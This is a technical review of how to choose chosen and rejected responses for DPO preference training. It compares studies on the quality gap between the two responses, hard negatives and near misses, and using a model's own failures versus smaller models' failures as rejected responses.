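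| Mean + 1 SD | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| Mean + 2 SD | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

With the chosen response fixed, changing the rejected response moved the LC win rate by 8 to 22 points. Most of that difference came from pairs that were too close in quality. When the rejected response was 2 SD above the mean, the training loss barely fell, and Xiao and colleagues think the model could not tell the two answers apart. Lowering the rejected response from the mean to 2 SD below it added at most 1.3 points for the Llama models, but 2.3 for Mistral base and 5.3 for Mistral instruct.

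For all four models, using the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one gives worse results than using the answer at 2 SD below the mean. The wider gap probably doesn't explain this. If the scores are roughly normal, the lowest of 200 is only about 0.7 SD further down, yet using it lowered Llama instruct's result by 5 points, while moving from the mean to 2 SD below it changed the result by less than half a point. The lowest-scoring answers may have distinct faults, such as being cut off or repetitive, or they may be ordinary answers that the reward model scored too low. Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting, because these pairs gave the lowest training loss.

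They also tried picking the answers closest to 3 and 4 SD from the mean and found no substantial difference from using the lowest and highest answers. This result adds little, because in a pool of 200 the answer closest to 4 SD below the mean will usually be the lowest one.

Their final recipe pairs the highest-scoring answer in the whole pool with the lowest-scoring of five samples. The rejected answer stays at about the same level however many answers the developer draws, and the results improved as the pool grew. The lowest of five is on average about 1.2 SD below the mean, not 2. In the table above, the results for rejected answers at 1 and 2 SD below the mean differ by half a point or less for the Llama models, but by more than 2 points for the Mistral models.

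### Better chosen responses or a wider gap?

Pan and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in DPO. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the model that Geng and colleagues used, and took prompts from UltraFeedback (41,633 after filtering) and Open Assistant 2 (4,603). The answers came from the datasets and from Mistral models. Pan and colleagues scored the answers with a 27B Skywork reward model and sorted five per prompt into tiers from best to worst. Each result is the mean of three runs.

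For UltraFeedback, the table gives the LC win rate and the average over the other four reported benchmarks, which cover knowledge, instruction following, truthfulness and arithmetic.

| Chosen / rejected | LC win rate | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 69.9 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 69.1 |
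| High / worst | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 68.6 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 68.3 |

Improving the chosen response from low to best raised the length-controlled win rate by 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected response from high to worst raised it by only 2.9. The pattern was the same on Open Assistant 2, with smaller gains of 5.7 and 1.3 points. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen response limits performance and that the quality of the rejected response has no consistent effect.

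The last column weakens that conclusion. On the other four benchmarks, a better chosen response raised scores by about 3 points and a worse rejected response by about 2, so the two mattered almost equally. On Open Assistant 2, however, the chosen response mattered far more on these benchmarks too, by 2.4 points to 0.3. The larger effect of the chosen response is clearest on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judges which of two answers looks better.

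In a second experiment, Pan and colleagues controlled the gap directly. They built four datasets that combined a wide or narrow gap with better or worse chosen responses. They made two more by keeping the chosen responses of an existing dataset and replacing the rejected ones.

| Dataset | Average score of chosen response | Average gap | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chosen, wide gap | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
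| The same chosen responses, narrower gap | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| Better chosen, narrow gap | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| The same chosen responses, wider gap | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| Worse chosen, wide gap | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| Worse chosen, narrow gap | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap roughly constant added 8.7 points when the gap was wide and 7.1 when it was narrow. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses identical added 1.4 and 0.8 points. The paper also reports gap effects of 3.0 and 4.6 points, but those comparisons use datasets whose chosen responses also differ in quality, so 1.4 and 0.8 are better estimates of the gap's effect.

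The two changes differed in size, but the result holds after adjusting for this. LC win rate rose by 2.3 to 4.0 points for each point added to the chosen response's reward model score, and by 0.3 to 0.9 points for each point added to the gap.

Pan and colleagues also replaced 10% of the data with pairs containing answers from the model being trained. This raised the LC win rate from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor. Raising the share to 20% gave no further improvement.

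### Can a model do better than its chosen responses?

Pan and colleagues support their experiments with a formula for the model that DPO would reach with unlimited data and training. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the dataset draws its chosen responses from one distribution, $\pi_w$, and its rejected responses independently from another, $\pi_l$. Take any two answers, $a$ and $b$. The dataset marks $a$ as better than $b$ in proportion to $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and $b$ as better than $a$ in proportion to $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. The DPO loss is lowest when the odds implied by the margin match the odds in the data:

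$$e^{m} = \frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)}$$

Writing out the margin $m$ between $a$ and $b$ and solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

So DPO raises the probability of the kinds of answers that are more common among the chosen responses than the rejected ones. This holds whether or not the labelers behave as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) derive the same ratio for reward models, whose fitted score is $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$. They warn that the independence assumption fails when a developer makes one answer by editing the other.

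Pan and colleagues read the formula as a reason to care less about rejected responses. Suppose two sets of rejected responses differ only in answers the chosen set almost never contains, with dull answers in one and nonsense in the other. Both sets give those answers a ratio near zero, so the resulting models are similar. If $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are nearly the same, the ratio is close to one everywhere and the model learns almost nothing. Some contrast is therefore necessary, but past a certain point more of it has little effect.

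They also conclude that the chosen responses limit how good the model can become, but the formula doesn't support this in general. In their example, beta is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, so the optimum is exactly $\pi_w$ and the model learns to write like the chosen set. But as they note, developers usually set beta to 0.1 or less, which raises the ratio to at least the tenth power.

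An invented example shows how much this matters. The developer wants a warmer assistant, and the rejected responses again come from the reference model.

| Kind of answer | Reference and rejected | Chosen | Optimum, beta = 1 | Optimum, beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 10% | 20% | 20% | 99.4% |
| Neutral | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.6% |
| Blunt | 30% | 20% | 20% | less than 0.1% |

Only a fifth of the chosen responses are warm, yet at a beta of 0.1 the optimal model is warm almost every time. Under the formula, a model can therefore become much better than the average chosen response, as Geng and colleagues observed with weak teachers. The formula would amplify an incidental difference in the same way. Real training stops long before the model reaches this optimum.

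The formula can't explain every case of overshooting. In the test with bold headings, every chosen response had three headings and every rejected one had two, so an answer with 81 headings appears in neither set and its ratio is zero divided by zero. By a related theorem from Pan and colleagues, training doesn't change the probability of an answer that never appears in the data. That holds only if the probability of each answer can change independently of the others. A language model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so a trend toward more headings in the data can lead it to write 81 headings even though no training response had more than three.

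### When DPO turns into imitation

In another result, Pan and colleagues fix the chosen responses in advance and sample a fresh rejected response from the current model at every step. For a small beta, the average gradient is then approximately

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

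The first term in the brackets is the SFT loss on the chosen responses. The second is a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model (KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are).

The rejected responses drop out because they come from the model's own distribution. Training lowers each answer in proportion to how often the model writes it, and since the probabilities have to sum to one, these pushes cancel on average:

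$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = 0$$

The experiments agree fairly well. On UltraFeedback, this version of DPO reached an LC win rate of 37.6, compared with 35.8 for plain SFT on the same chosen responses. On Open Assistant 2, the win rates were 19.0 and 18.7.

Maiya and colleagues paired a teacher's answers with the student's own ordinary ones for their personas. At the start of training, such pairs push the model in the same average direction as SFT on the teacher's answers, because the effects of the rejected responses cancel out. Poor chosen responses will therefore make the model worse. The cancellation fails when the rejected responses don't follow the model's own distribution, as when a judge picks the worst of several samples or the responses come from another model. Geng and colleagues used rejected responses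 from a weaker model, which is how DPO could improve their student on chosen answers that made it worse under SFT.

### How far the two studies really disagree

These results seem to contradict those of Geng and colleagues, who found that widening the gap helped until the gains leveled off, and that using a stronger model to generate the chosen answers added little. Both studies trained the same student model, so the choice of student can't explain the difference.

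Geng and colleagues and Pan and colleagues measured the gap on scales that are not comparable. Geng and colleagues' plateau began at a gap of about 0.55 points between two models' average ratings on a five-point scale. Pan and colleagues used reward-model scores for individual answers, with average gaps from 1.3 to 4.5. If those scores behave like Bradley–Terry scores, the better answer wins 79% of the time even at the smallest gap, 1.34. The controlled experiment therefore contains no near ties, and all of its gaps may lie on the plateau.

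In Geng and colleagues' data, which includes the narrow gaps, good chosen responses alone were not enough. Pairing chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 72B with rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model made the student worse. But their sweep changed the chosen model and the gap together, so Pan and colleagues' experiment, which swapped the rejected responses, is the better control.

The choice of benchmark explains some of the remaining difference between the two findings. Pan and colleagues base their conclusion mainly on AlpacaEval 2, while Geng and colleagues average eleven benchmarks, most of which test skills that depend less on how an answer reads.

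Xiao and colleagues' 21 combinations include both narrow and wide gaps, measured on the same scale. This table shows their LC win rates, averaged over the four starting models. Positions are in standard deviations from the mean.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Gap in SD | Average LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 2 | 22.6 |
| +1 | −1 | 2 | 26.1 |
| +2 | 0 | 2 | 27.4 |
| +2 | +1 | 1 | 20.9 |
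| +2 | −1 | 3 | 28.7 |
| +2 | −2 | 4 | 29.6 |

With the gap held at 2 SD, raising the quality of both answers by 2 SD added 4.8 points, which is the effect Pan and colleagues describe. With the chosen answer fixed at +2 SD, widening the gap from 1 SD to 2 SD added 6.5 points, and widening it from 2 SD to 4 SD added 2.1 more. So the gap matters more than the chosen answer's quality when the two answers are close in quality, and less once they clearly differ.

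A developer with a pool of scored answers can therefore use the best one as the chosen response and pick a rejected response at least 2 SD below it. Searching for a much worse one isn't worth much effort. This evidence comes from answers the model wrote itself, so it doesn't show how much a chosen response from a far stronger model would add.

### Raising the minimum gap

Tsai and colleagues varied the minimum quality gap in their study of Direct Nash Optimization. In each of three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote five answers per prompt, and GPT-4o scored these and one of its own from 0 to 6. Answers that scored at least 5 could serve as chosen responses.

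| Minimum gap | Pairs | Average score, chosen / rejected | LC win rate against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 5.78 / 3.70 | 36.6 |
| 2 | 55,402 | 5.81 / 3.39 | 37.7 |
| 3 | 24,926 | 5.79 / 2.01 | 39.0 |
| 4 | 13,575 | 5.82 / 1.42 | 37.4 |
| 5 | 1,815 | 5.97 / 0.92 | 38.1 |

The chosen responses have almost the same average score in every row, so the comparison nearly isolates the effect of the gap. The LC win rate moved by at most 2.4 points, which fits the small effect that Pan and colleagues found with identical chosen responses. Even the lowest threshold leaves an average gap of 2.1 points on a seven-step scale, so near ties are rare here too.

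The number of pairs fell by almost 99% from the first row to the last, and the result got no worse. At the batch size of 32 that Tsai and colleagues used, 1,815 pairs make only about 57 batches. The model may have learned more from each pair with a very wide gap, or a small set of pairs may be enough to get most of the gain at any gap. We can't tell which from this sweep, because raising the threshold changed both the gap and the amount of training.

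Tsai and colleagues (2024) trained each model once and warn that differences of a few points between single runs are only suggestive. GPT-4o also scored the training answers, wrote some of them and judged the final comparison. The order of the five rows therefore means little, and a threshold anywhere from 1 to 5 probably worked about equally well in this setup.

### Do close pairs teach more?

Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) argue instead for a narrower gap in *Instruction Quality Matters*. They claim that a trivially bad rejected response makes a pair too easy, so its weight in the DPO gradient soon shrinks toward zero. A better rejected response would keep the pair informative for longer.

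The mechanism is real, but it doesn't show that wide pairs teach less. As Tsai and colleagues point out in discussing their thresholds, all pairs start with the same weight. A pair's weight falls only after the model has learned to separate its two answers, and by then the pair has already had its effect, whether good or bad. A low weight late in training is a reason to add new pairs or stop, but it doesn't mean the easy pairs were useless. The argument also assumes that margins grow fastest for pairs with a wide quality gap, which isn't necessarily true.

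Lee, Lee and Chang had GPT-4o rewrite unclear prompts before the model answered them. With DPO on Llama 3 8B, this raised the length-controlled (LC) win rate from 11.9 to 18.8. In a sample of 1,500 prompts with 16 answers each, the best answer scored 0.150 on average for the clearest prompts and 0.128 for the least clear, and the worst scored 0.092 and 0.063. The gap was slightly narrower for the clear prompts (0.058 against 0.065), but their chosen responses were also better, so the higher win rate fits Pan and colleagues' view at least as well. None of the experiments held the chosen responses fixed while varying the gap.

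Pukdee and colleagues give a counterargument that favors wider gaps when training reward models. A model ranks two answers correctly whenever its error in estimating their score difference is smaller than the true difference, so a wider gap leaves room for larger errors. In a synthetic test with 16 items, they compared a set of true scores with a version that kept the same ranking but spaced the scores evenly, so that no two were very close. The evenly spaced scores led to more accurate rankings, but the advantage shrank as the number of comparisons grew.

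That test changed the scores but not which answers were compared. It supports using a judging criterion that separates answers clearly, such as a detailed rubric for warmth, but it doesn't show that a developer should keep only the pairs with the widest gaps. When Pukdee and colleagues varied the rejected responses instead, both very easy and very hard ones tended to make the rankings less accurate. Extreme choices leave parts of the answer space poorly linked by comparisons, which they call low connectivity. This is close to the Fisher information result that moderate differences give the most precise estimate of a score.

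They checked the idea on four public datasets by training a small reward model on 10,000 pairs from each and testing it on UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Learned score difference | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP, a set of comparisons between Reddit replies, has the smallest score differences but beats both safety-related datasets, apparently because its comparisons cover more of the test's subjects. UltraFeedback does best partly because the test comes from the same source. Four datasets are too few to show whether gap size or subject coverage matters more, but the results suggest that a wide gap won't make up for comparisons on the wrong subject.

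### Predicting the gap before paying for labels

Pairing the best answer with the worst requires a score for every answer in the pool. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) try to find pairs with a wide quality gap while having a judge label only two answers per prompt. Thirty open models from 12 families answer each prompt. A reward model predicts a score for every answer and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, and a selection rule then picks two answers for the judge to compare. After each batch, the reward model trains on all the labels collected so far.

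DeltaUCB, one of their two new rules, picks the pair with the widest plausible quality gap. It calculates this gap by subtracting the bottom of one answer's uncertainty range from the top of the other's. If one pair has predicted scores of 2 and 0, each uncertain by 1, its widest plausible gap is 4. If another pair has predicted scores of 2.5 and 0, each uncertain by 0.2, its widest plausible gap is 2.9. DeltaUCB picks the first pair, although its predicted gap is narrower, and the reward model learns more from the label.

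The other rule, double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS), uses random draws that each give every answer a score from the reward model's plausible range for that answer. It pairs the highest-scoring answer in one draw with the lowest-scoring answer in another. An older method, double Thompson sampling, takes the highest-scoring answer in both draws, so it tends to compare two good answers.

Melikidze and colleagues report that their two rules consistently beat the older ones, both for DPO and for training reward models, and matched or exceeded earlier methods with as little as a sixth of the data. Comparing DRTS with the older sampling method bears directly on the dispute about the gap, because both look for an excellent answer and differ mainly in whether the other answer is good or bad. If only the quality of the chosen response mattered, the two methods should do about equally well.

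Choosing the widest gap here is compatible with Xiao and colleagues' warning about the lowest-scoring answer, because among 30 answers with normally distributed scores, the lowest lies about 2 SD below the mean, where they recommend taking the rejected response. The mix of models is a greater risk. The top answers will tend to come from the strongest models in the pool and the bottom ones from the weakest, so a model's style can correlate with the label even though no rule uses the model's identity to select answers.

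## Choosing the rejected response: near misses or clear failures

A rejected response can be wrong in many ways. If a user asks for code that returns the largest number in a list, the rejected response could be code that returns the smallest number, code that fails only when every number is negative, or a string of random characters. Researchers in older branches of machine learning mostly came to favor near misses, but the evidence from language models is more mixed.

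### Where the preference for near misses comes from

In 1970, Patrick Winston wrote a program at MIT that learned concepts such as "arch" from descriptions of toy blocks. It relied on what he called near misses, examples that fail to be an arch for only one reason. For instance, two upright blocks with a third on top are a near miss if the upright blocks touch. Because this is the only difference from a real arch, the program could conclude that the supports need a gap between them. A single block would not have shown this, because it differs from an arch in too many ways.

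Later researchers used the term hard negative for a wrong example that the learner finds difficult to tell from a right one. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network to turn a photo of a face into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives it a position in space. Two photos of the same person should lie close together. Each training example had an anchor photo, a positive (the same person) and a negative (someone else). With $d_p$ and $d_n$ as the squared distances from the anchor to the positive and the negative, the loss was

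$$\max(0,\; d_p - d_n + 0.2)$$

Once the negative is 0.2 farther from the anchor than the positive is, the loss and its gradient are zero. Most randomly chosen photos of other people already meet this condition, so Schroff and colleagues searched each batch for negatives that didn't.

A more common loss today is InfoNCE, which uses a softmax to pick the right example out of many wrong ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau}+\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

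Here $s_+$ is the similarity between the anchor and the positive, $s_j$ is the similarity between the anchor and negative $j$, and $\tau$ is the temperature, a constant. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) shows that the gradient on each negative's similarity is proportional to $e^{s_j/\tau}$. The table gives an example with three negatives.

| Negative | Similarity to anchor | Share of the push, $\tau=0.1$ | Share of the push, $\tau=0.5$ |
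|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.8 | 95.2% | 57.1% |
| Medium | 0.5 | 4.7% | 31.3% |
| Easy | 0.0 | 0.03% | 11.5% |

At the lower temperature, nearly all of the push falls on the hardest negative. If the positive has a similarity of 0.9, removing that negative would also cut the total push to about a fifteenth. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) describes this concentration as InfoNCE focusing its penalty on hard negatives without anyone labeling them as hard.

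The loss can only do this if the batch contains a hard negative. Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2020) argued in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval* that this almost never happens in text search. A collection may hold millions of documents, but only a few are easy to confuse with the right one for a given query. Random documents therefore produce a loss and gradient near zero, and the model learns slowly. Their method, ANCE, searches the whole collection with a recent copy of the model, draws negatives from the top 200 results, and repeats the search as the model changes.

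Random negatives had no overlap with the 100 documents that the model scored highest. Negatives found by keyword search had 15% overlap, while ANCE's negatives started at 63% and rose to 100%. ANCE's negatives also produced gradients orders of magnitude larger than those from random negatives. On a web search benchmark that rewards placing the right passage near the top, random negatives gave a score of 0.261, keyword negatives 0.299 and ANCE 0.330. Taking the hardest negatives within each batch gave only 0.256, presumably because even the hardest document in a small random batch is easy.

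### False negatives and collapse

The obvious next step is to always use the hardest negative, but this fails for two reasons.

Some of the hardest negatives are false negatives, examples that actually belong with the anchor. *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (Robinson, Chuang and colleagues, 2020) studies training without labels, where nobody knows which examples belong together. If the anchor is a photo of an oak, the most similar photo in the collection may well be another oak, and training would push the two apart. Suppose 10% of the candidates are the same species as the anchor, and a preference for similar photos makes each of them five times as likely to be picked as each of the others. The share of false negatives then rises from 10% to 36%. Robinson and colleagues made hardness adjustable and subtracted an estimate of the false negatives' contribution. This correction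 is approximate, so its errors do more damage as the negatives get harder.

*SimANS* (2022) found that the useful negative examples in text retrieval fall between randomly chosen documents and the top-ranked ones. Random documents gave gradients near zero, and the top-ranked ones were often relevant documents that nobody had labeled. Documents ranked close to the known right answer gave larger gradients that varied less.

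Collapse can happen even when every label is right. Schroff and colleagues found that the hardest negatives could lead, early in training, to a network that gives every face the same embedding. When a negative is closer to the anchor than the positive is, their loss exceeds 0.2. The network can lower it to exactly 0.2 by putting every face at the same point, which makes both distances zero. They therefore used "semi-hard" negatives, which are farther from the anchor than the positive is, but by less than 0.2. The loss on these negatives is already below 0.2, so collapse would raise it.

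### What carries over to a preference pair

With a single negative, InfoNCE becomes $-\log\sigma\big((s_+-s_1)/\tau\big)$, which has the same form as the DPO loss, but the two losses weight examples differently at the start of training. A retrieval model already gives easy negatives low scores, so they have almost no weight from the first step. In DPO, every pair starts with the same weight, however unlikely the rejected response is. ANCE's argument about vanishing gradients therefore applies to DPO only later in training, once the model has separated the two answers.

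A DPO pair also has only one rejected response, so the loss can't give more weight to the hardest of several negatives. Developers who want hard negatives have to choose them when building the pairs.

Harder rejected responses may in fact produce shorter gradients. DPO lowers the log-probability of the rejected text, and a token to which the model already assigns a probability near 1 has a very short log-probability gradient. Cai and colleagues measured gradients on the final layer of a 14B model. For rejected responses sampled from that model, which were the most probable under it, the average gradient had a length of 1.56. For responses sampled from smaller models, the length ranged from 2.12 to 3.15.

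The danger of false negatives carries over to preference learning. If a rejected response is actually correct, the pair is mislabeled, and a developer who looks for rejected responses that closely resemble correct ones will find more of these pairs. This danger mostly disappears when a program can check the answer. Collapse is loosely analogous to likelihood displacement, in which training against a response that closely resembles the chosen one can lower the probability of both.

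Part of the retrieval argument seems to imply that the best rejected responses are on-policy. ANCE trains on the mistakes that the model would currently make, and for a language model those are its own wrong answers.

### A test with verified failures

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (October 2026) tests that idea by varying only the source of the rejected responses. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7B to 72B parameters, first with SFT on GPT-4o's solutions to about 76,000 programming problems, then with DPO on another 24,248 problems. The chosen responses were GPT-4o solutions that passed all the unit tests. Every rejected response failed at least one test, which rules out most false negatives.

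One set of the student's own failures came from the original model and another from the model after SFT. The other sources were smaller Qwen2.5 models. The main score is the percentage of programs that passed on 5,000 new problems, averaged over four samples per problem. The last two columns give the score when the model always takes the most likely next token.

| Student | SFT on chosen responses only | Own failures, better version | Smaller models' failures | Own failures, most likely tokens | Smaller models, most likely tokens |
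|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3 | 54.6 | 57.4–58.5 | 58.9 | 59.8–60.5 |
| 14B | 60.9 | 59.6 | 61.6–62.6 | 63.3 | 63.6–64.4 |
| 32B | 64.5 | 63.9 | 64.7–65.5 | 65.8 | 65.8–66.9 |
| 72B | 65.0 | 65.9 | 66.7–67.5 | 68.3 | 68.1–68.6 |

On the main score, rejected responses from a smaller Qwen model worked better than both versions of the student's own failures in all 18 combinations of student and source. The same was true of nine further combinations with Llama models as the source. For the three smaller students, using their own failures was worse than using no rejected responses. The smaller models also took less computation to run, an estimated 0.9% to 50% of what the student needed.

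However, the advantage depends on how the student picks its tokens. When it always picks the most likely one, the advantage shrinks to about a point at 14B and disappears at 72B. Results for the 14B student trained against its own post-SFT failures suggest why. Its average fell from 60.2 to 58.2, but the share of problems it solved at least once in four tries rose from 72.4% to 73.7%. Its answers seem to have become more varied, with more bad ones, while its best answers held up. Lowering the probability of texts that are very likely under the model would plausibly have that effect, although Cai and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

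They also replaced the rejected responses gradually. For the 14B student, they mixed failures from Llama 3.2 1B with failures from the student's original model.

| Share of rejected responses from the 1B model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 59.73 | 61.58 | 62.04 | 62.67 | 63.28 |

The first quarter brought more than half of the total gain, so a developer who already has a set of the model's own failures could try replacing some of them before generating a whole new set.

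The mathematics results are weaker. The chosen responses were correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and the rejected ones had wrong final answers. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the 7B, 14B and 32B students scored higher with rejected responses from any smaller Qwen model than with their own failures. The 72B student scored 91.8 with its own failures, 92.7 with those of the 32B model, and 91.5 to 91.7 with those of the other three smaller models. On problems from AIME, a school competition, the 7B student scored 14.2 with its own failures, 22.9 with those of one smaller model and 11.7 with those of another. These scores are very noisy because the two years of AIME used have only 60 problems. Cai and colleagues don't report repeated training runs for either subject.

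### When a near miss is the better choice

Cai and colleagues explain their results with a transfer score, which estimates whether a rejected response moves the model in a useful direction. They start with the direction in parameter space that would most quickly improve the student's performance on the task, $\hat u$. The score for a rejected response $y$ is

$$k(y) = \langle \hat u,\; \bar\phi_0 - \phi(y)\rangle$$

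where $\phi(y)$ is the gradient of its log-probability and $\bar\phi_0$ is the average gradient of some comparison set of rejected responses. A positive score means that replacing the comparison with $y$ makes the first training step more useful. A negative score only means that $y$ is worse than the comparison, and the pair may still help.

For a whole source, $a$ is the average absolute score, and $c$ is the share of the total absolute score that comes from negative scores. The source's net transfer, which is useful movement minus harmful movement, is $a(1-2c)$.

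For example, a prompt might ask for code that returns the largest number in a list, with `max(xs)` as the chosen response. The rejected response could be `min(xs)`, a clear failure, or `max(0, max(xs))`, a near miss that is wrong only when every number is negative. For the list [−3, −1], the three expressions return −1, −3 and 0, respectively.

Suppose the model has just two relevant features. One is +1 for code that selects the maximum and −1 for code that selects the minimum. The other is 1 if the code never returns less than zero. The chosen response is then (1, 0), the clear failure is (−1, 0) and the near miss is (1, 1). Subtracting each rejected response from the chosen one gives the difference vectors:

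- With the clear failure, the vector is (2, 0), which teaches the model to select the maximum.
- With the near miss, it is (0, −1), which teaches the model only to drop the zero limit. Selecting the maximum cancels out, because both answers do it.

Whether the near miss is better depends on what the student still gets wrong. The scores below use a neutral text with features (0, 0) as the comparison.

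| What the student needs to learn | $\hat u$ | Score of `min(xs)` | Score of `max(0, max(xs))` |
|---|---|---|---|
| To select the maximum | (1, 0) | +1 | −1 |
| To drop the zero limit | (0, −1) | 0 | +1 |
| Both, equally | (0.71, −0.71) | +0.71 | 0 |

A near miss is the right choice when the learner has already mastered everything except the point on which the two answers differ. If the learner still confuses maximum and minimum, a near miss leaves out the contrast it needs to learn from. Winston's program already had a description of an arch and only needed to refine it, so near misses suited it.

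The example explains how a student's own failures could be too close to the chosen responses, but it doesn't prove that this happened in the experiments. Nobody can calculate $\hat u$ exactly for a large model, and Cai and colleagues didn't estimate $a$ or $c$ for any of their sources. They tested consequences of the theory instead.

### Does it help to pick unlikely rejected responses?

Cai and colleagues suspected that near misses are more likely under the reference model than other failures. To test whether this matters, they sampled eight candidates per problem from each source and measured the average log-probability per token under the 14B student after SFT. They then selected rejected responses in three ways: favoring unlikely candidates, favoring likely ones, or ignoring likelihood. They kept a problem only if the three selected programs passed the same fraction of the tests and had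 nearly the same length, so the comparison isolates likelihood unusually well.

| Source of rejected code | Unlikely favored | No preference | Likely favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 63.3 | 63.1 | 62.8 |
| 1.5B | 63.1 | 62.4 | 61.9 |
| 3B | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.7 |
| 7B | 62.1 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| 14B (student's original model) | 59.9 | 59.4 | 59.5 |

Unlikely rejected responses gave higher scores than likely ones for all five sources. The largest difference was 1.26 points, for the 1.5B source (63.14 against 61.88), and the other four were between 0.45 and 0.63. Scores for the same source differed by up to about half a point between this experiment and the main one, which used slightly different problems, so the individual gaps aren't reliable, but the agreement across all five sources is more convincing.

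Likelihood can't be the whole reason why smaller models are better sources, though. Unlikely candidates from the student's original model had an average log-probability per token of −0.36, compared with −0.18 for likely candidates from the 7B model, yet they produced a worse student (59.9 against 61.5). In the main experiment, the 7B and 14B models' failures were almost equally likely under the reference model (−0.22 and −0.23), but training on the 7B model's failures gave a score two points higher. Something else about the student's own failures makes them less useful. Cai and colleagues found that these failures overlap more in which tests they fail, but the overlap didn't predict how well each source worked.

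### How much of a rejected response matters

A near miss should lose its value when paired with a different prompt, because it is no longer close to the right answer. Cai and colleagues tested this by pairing each problem with a rejected program written for another. They also tried shuffling the tokens of those programs and replacing the programs with gibberish of the same length.

| Rejected response | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
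|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT on chosen responses) | 56.3 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| Gibberish | 57.4 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.2 |
| Shuffled code from another problem | 57.9 | 61.7 | 65.2 | 65.7 |
| Intact code from another problem | 58.6 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 66.4 |
| Code for the same problem | 58.5 | 62.6 | 65.5 | 67.5 |

Using gibberish as the rejected response noticeably helped only the 7B student, even though training lowered the probability of gibberish more than that of any other kind of rejected response. A large drop in the rejected response's probability is therefore a poor sign of learning. Shuffled code worked better than gibberish for all four students. Intact code from the wrong problem gave about half or more of the improvement over gibberish that matching code gave.

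A student can't learn the right algorithm from shuffled tokens. A possible explanation is that real code, even when shuffled, cancels the part of the chosen response's gradient that merely makes the model write more code, so the remainder is closer to what makes the chosen response good. Gibberish has little in common with the chosen response, so it would cancel almost nothing. This explanation would fit the general advice to keep incidental differences small, but the experiment doesn't test it.

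Another study also found that implausible failures make bad negatives. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) trains on a mix of stored solutions and the model's own attempts, with a loss other than DPO. Adding one wrong solution per prompt to two correct ones raised the average mathematics score by 1.40 points, but adding a second wrong one lowered it by 0.45. The kind of wrong solution mattered more than the number. Nearly correct ones raised the average by 2.02 points compared with using none, while clearly invalid ones lowered it by 0.52. These results don't contradict those of Cai and colleagues, even though they seem to support near misses, because the smaller models in that study wrote real attempts at the problem. Both studies favor a serious attempt that fails over text that is hardly an attempt.

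### The case for the model's own mistakes

There is a good theoretical argument for on-policy rejected responses. Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$. The log-probability gradients of everything it might write average to zero, so the average gradients of its wrong and right answers, $\bar g_{\text{wrong}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{right}}$, satisfy

$$(1-p)\,\bar g_{\text{wrong}} = -\,p\,\bar g_{\text{right}}$$

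Pushing the model away from its own wrong answers is therefore the same, on average, as pushing it toward its own right ones. This holds only for fresh samples from the current model, so it isn't guaranteed for wrong answers from another model. Cai and colleagues sampled all their rejected responses before DPO began, so as the student trained, those responses became less like what it would currently write. Their results are evidence against using a fixed set of the student's old failures, but they don't show whether regularly refreshing the set would work better. ANCE refreshed its negatives during training because a fixed set goes out of date as the model changes.

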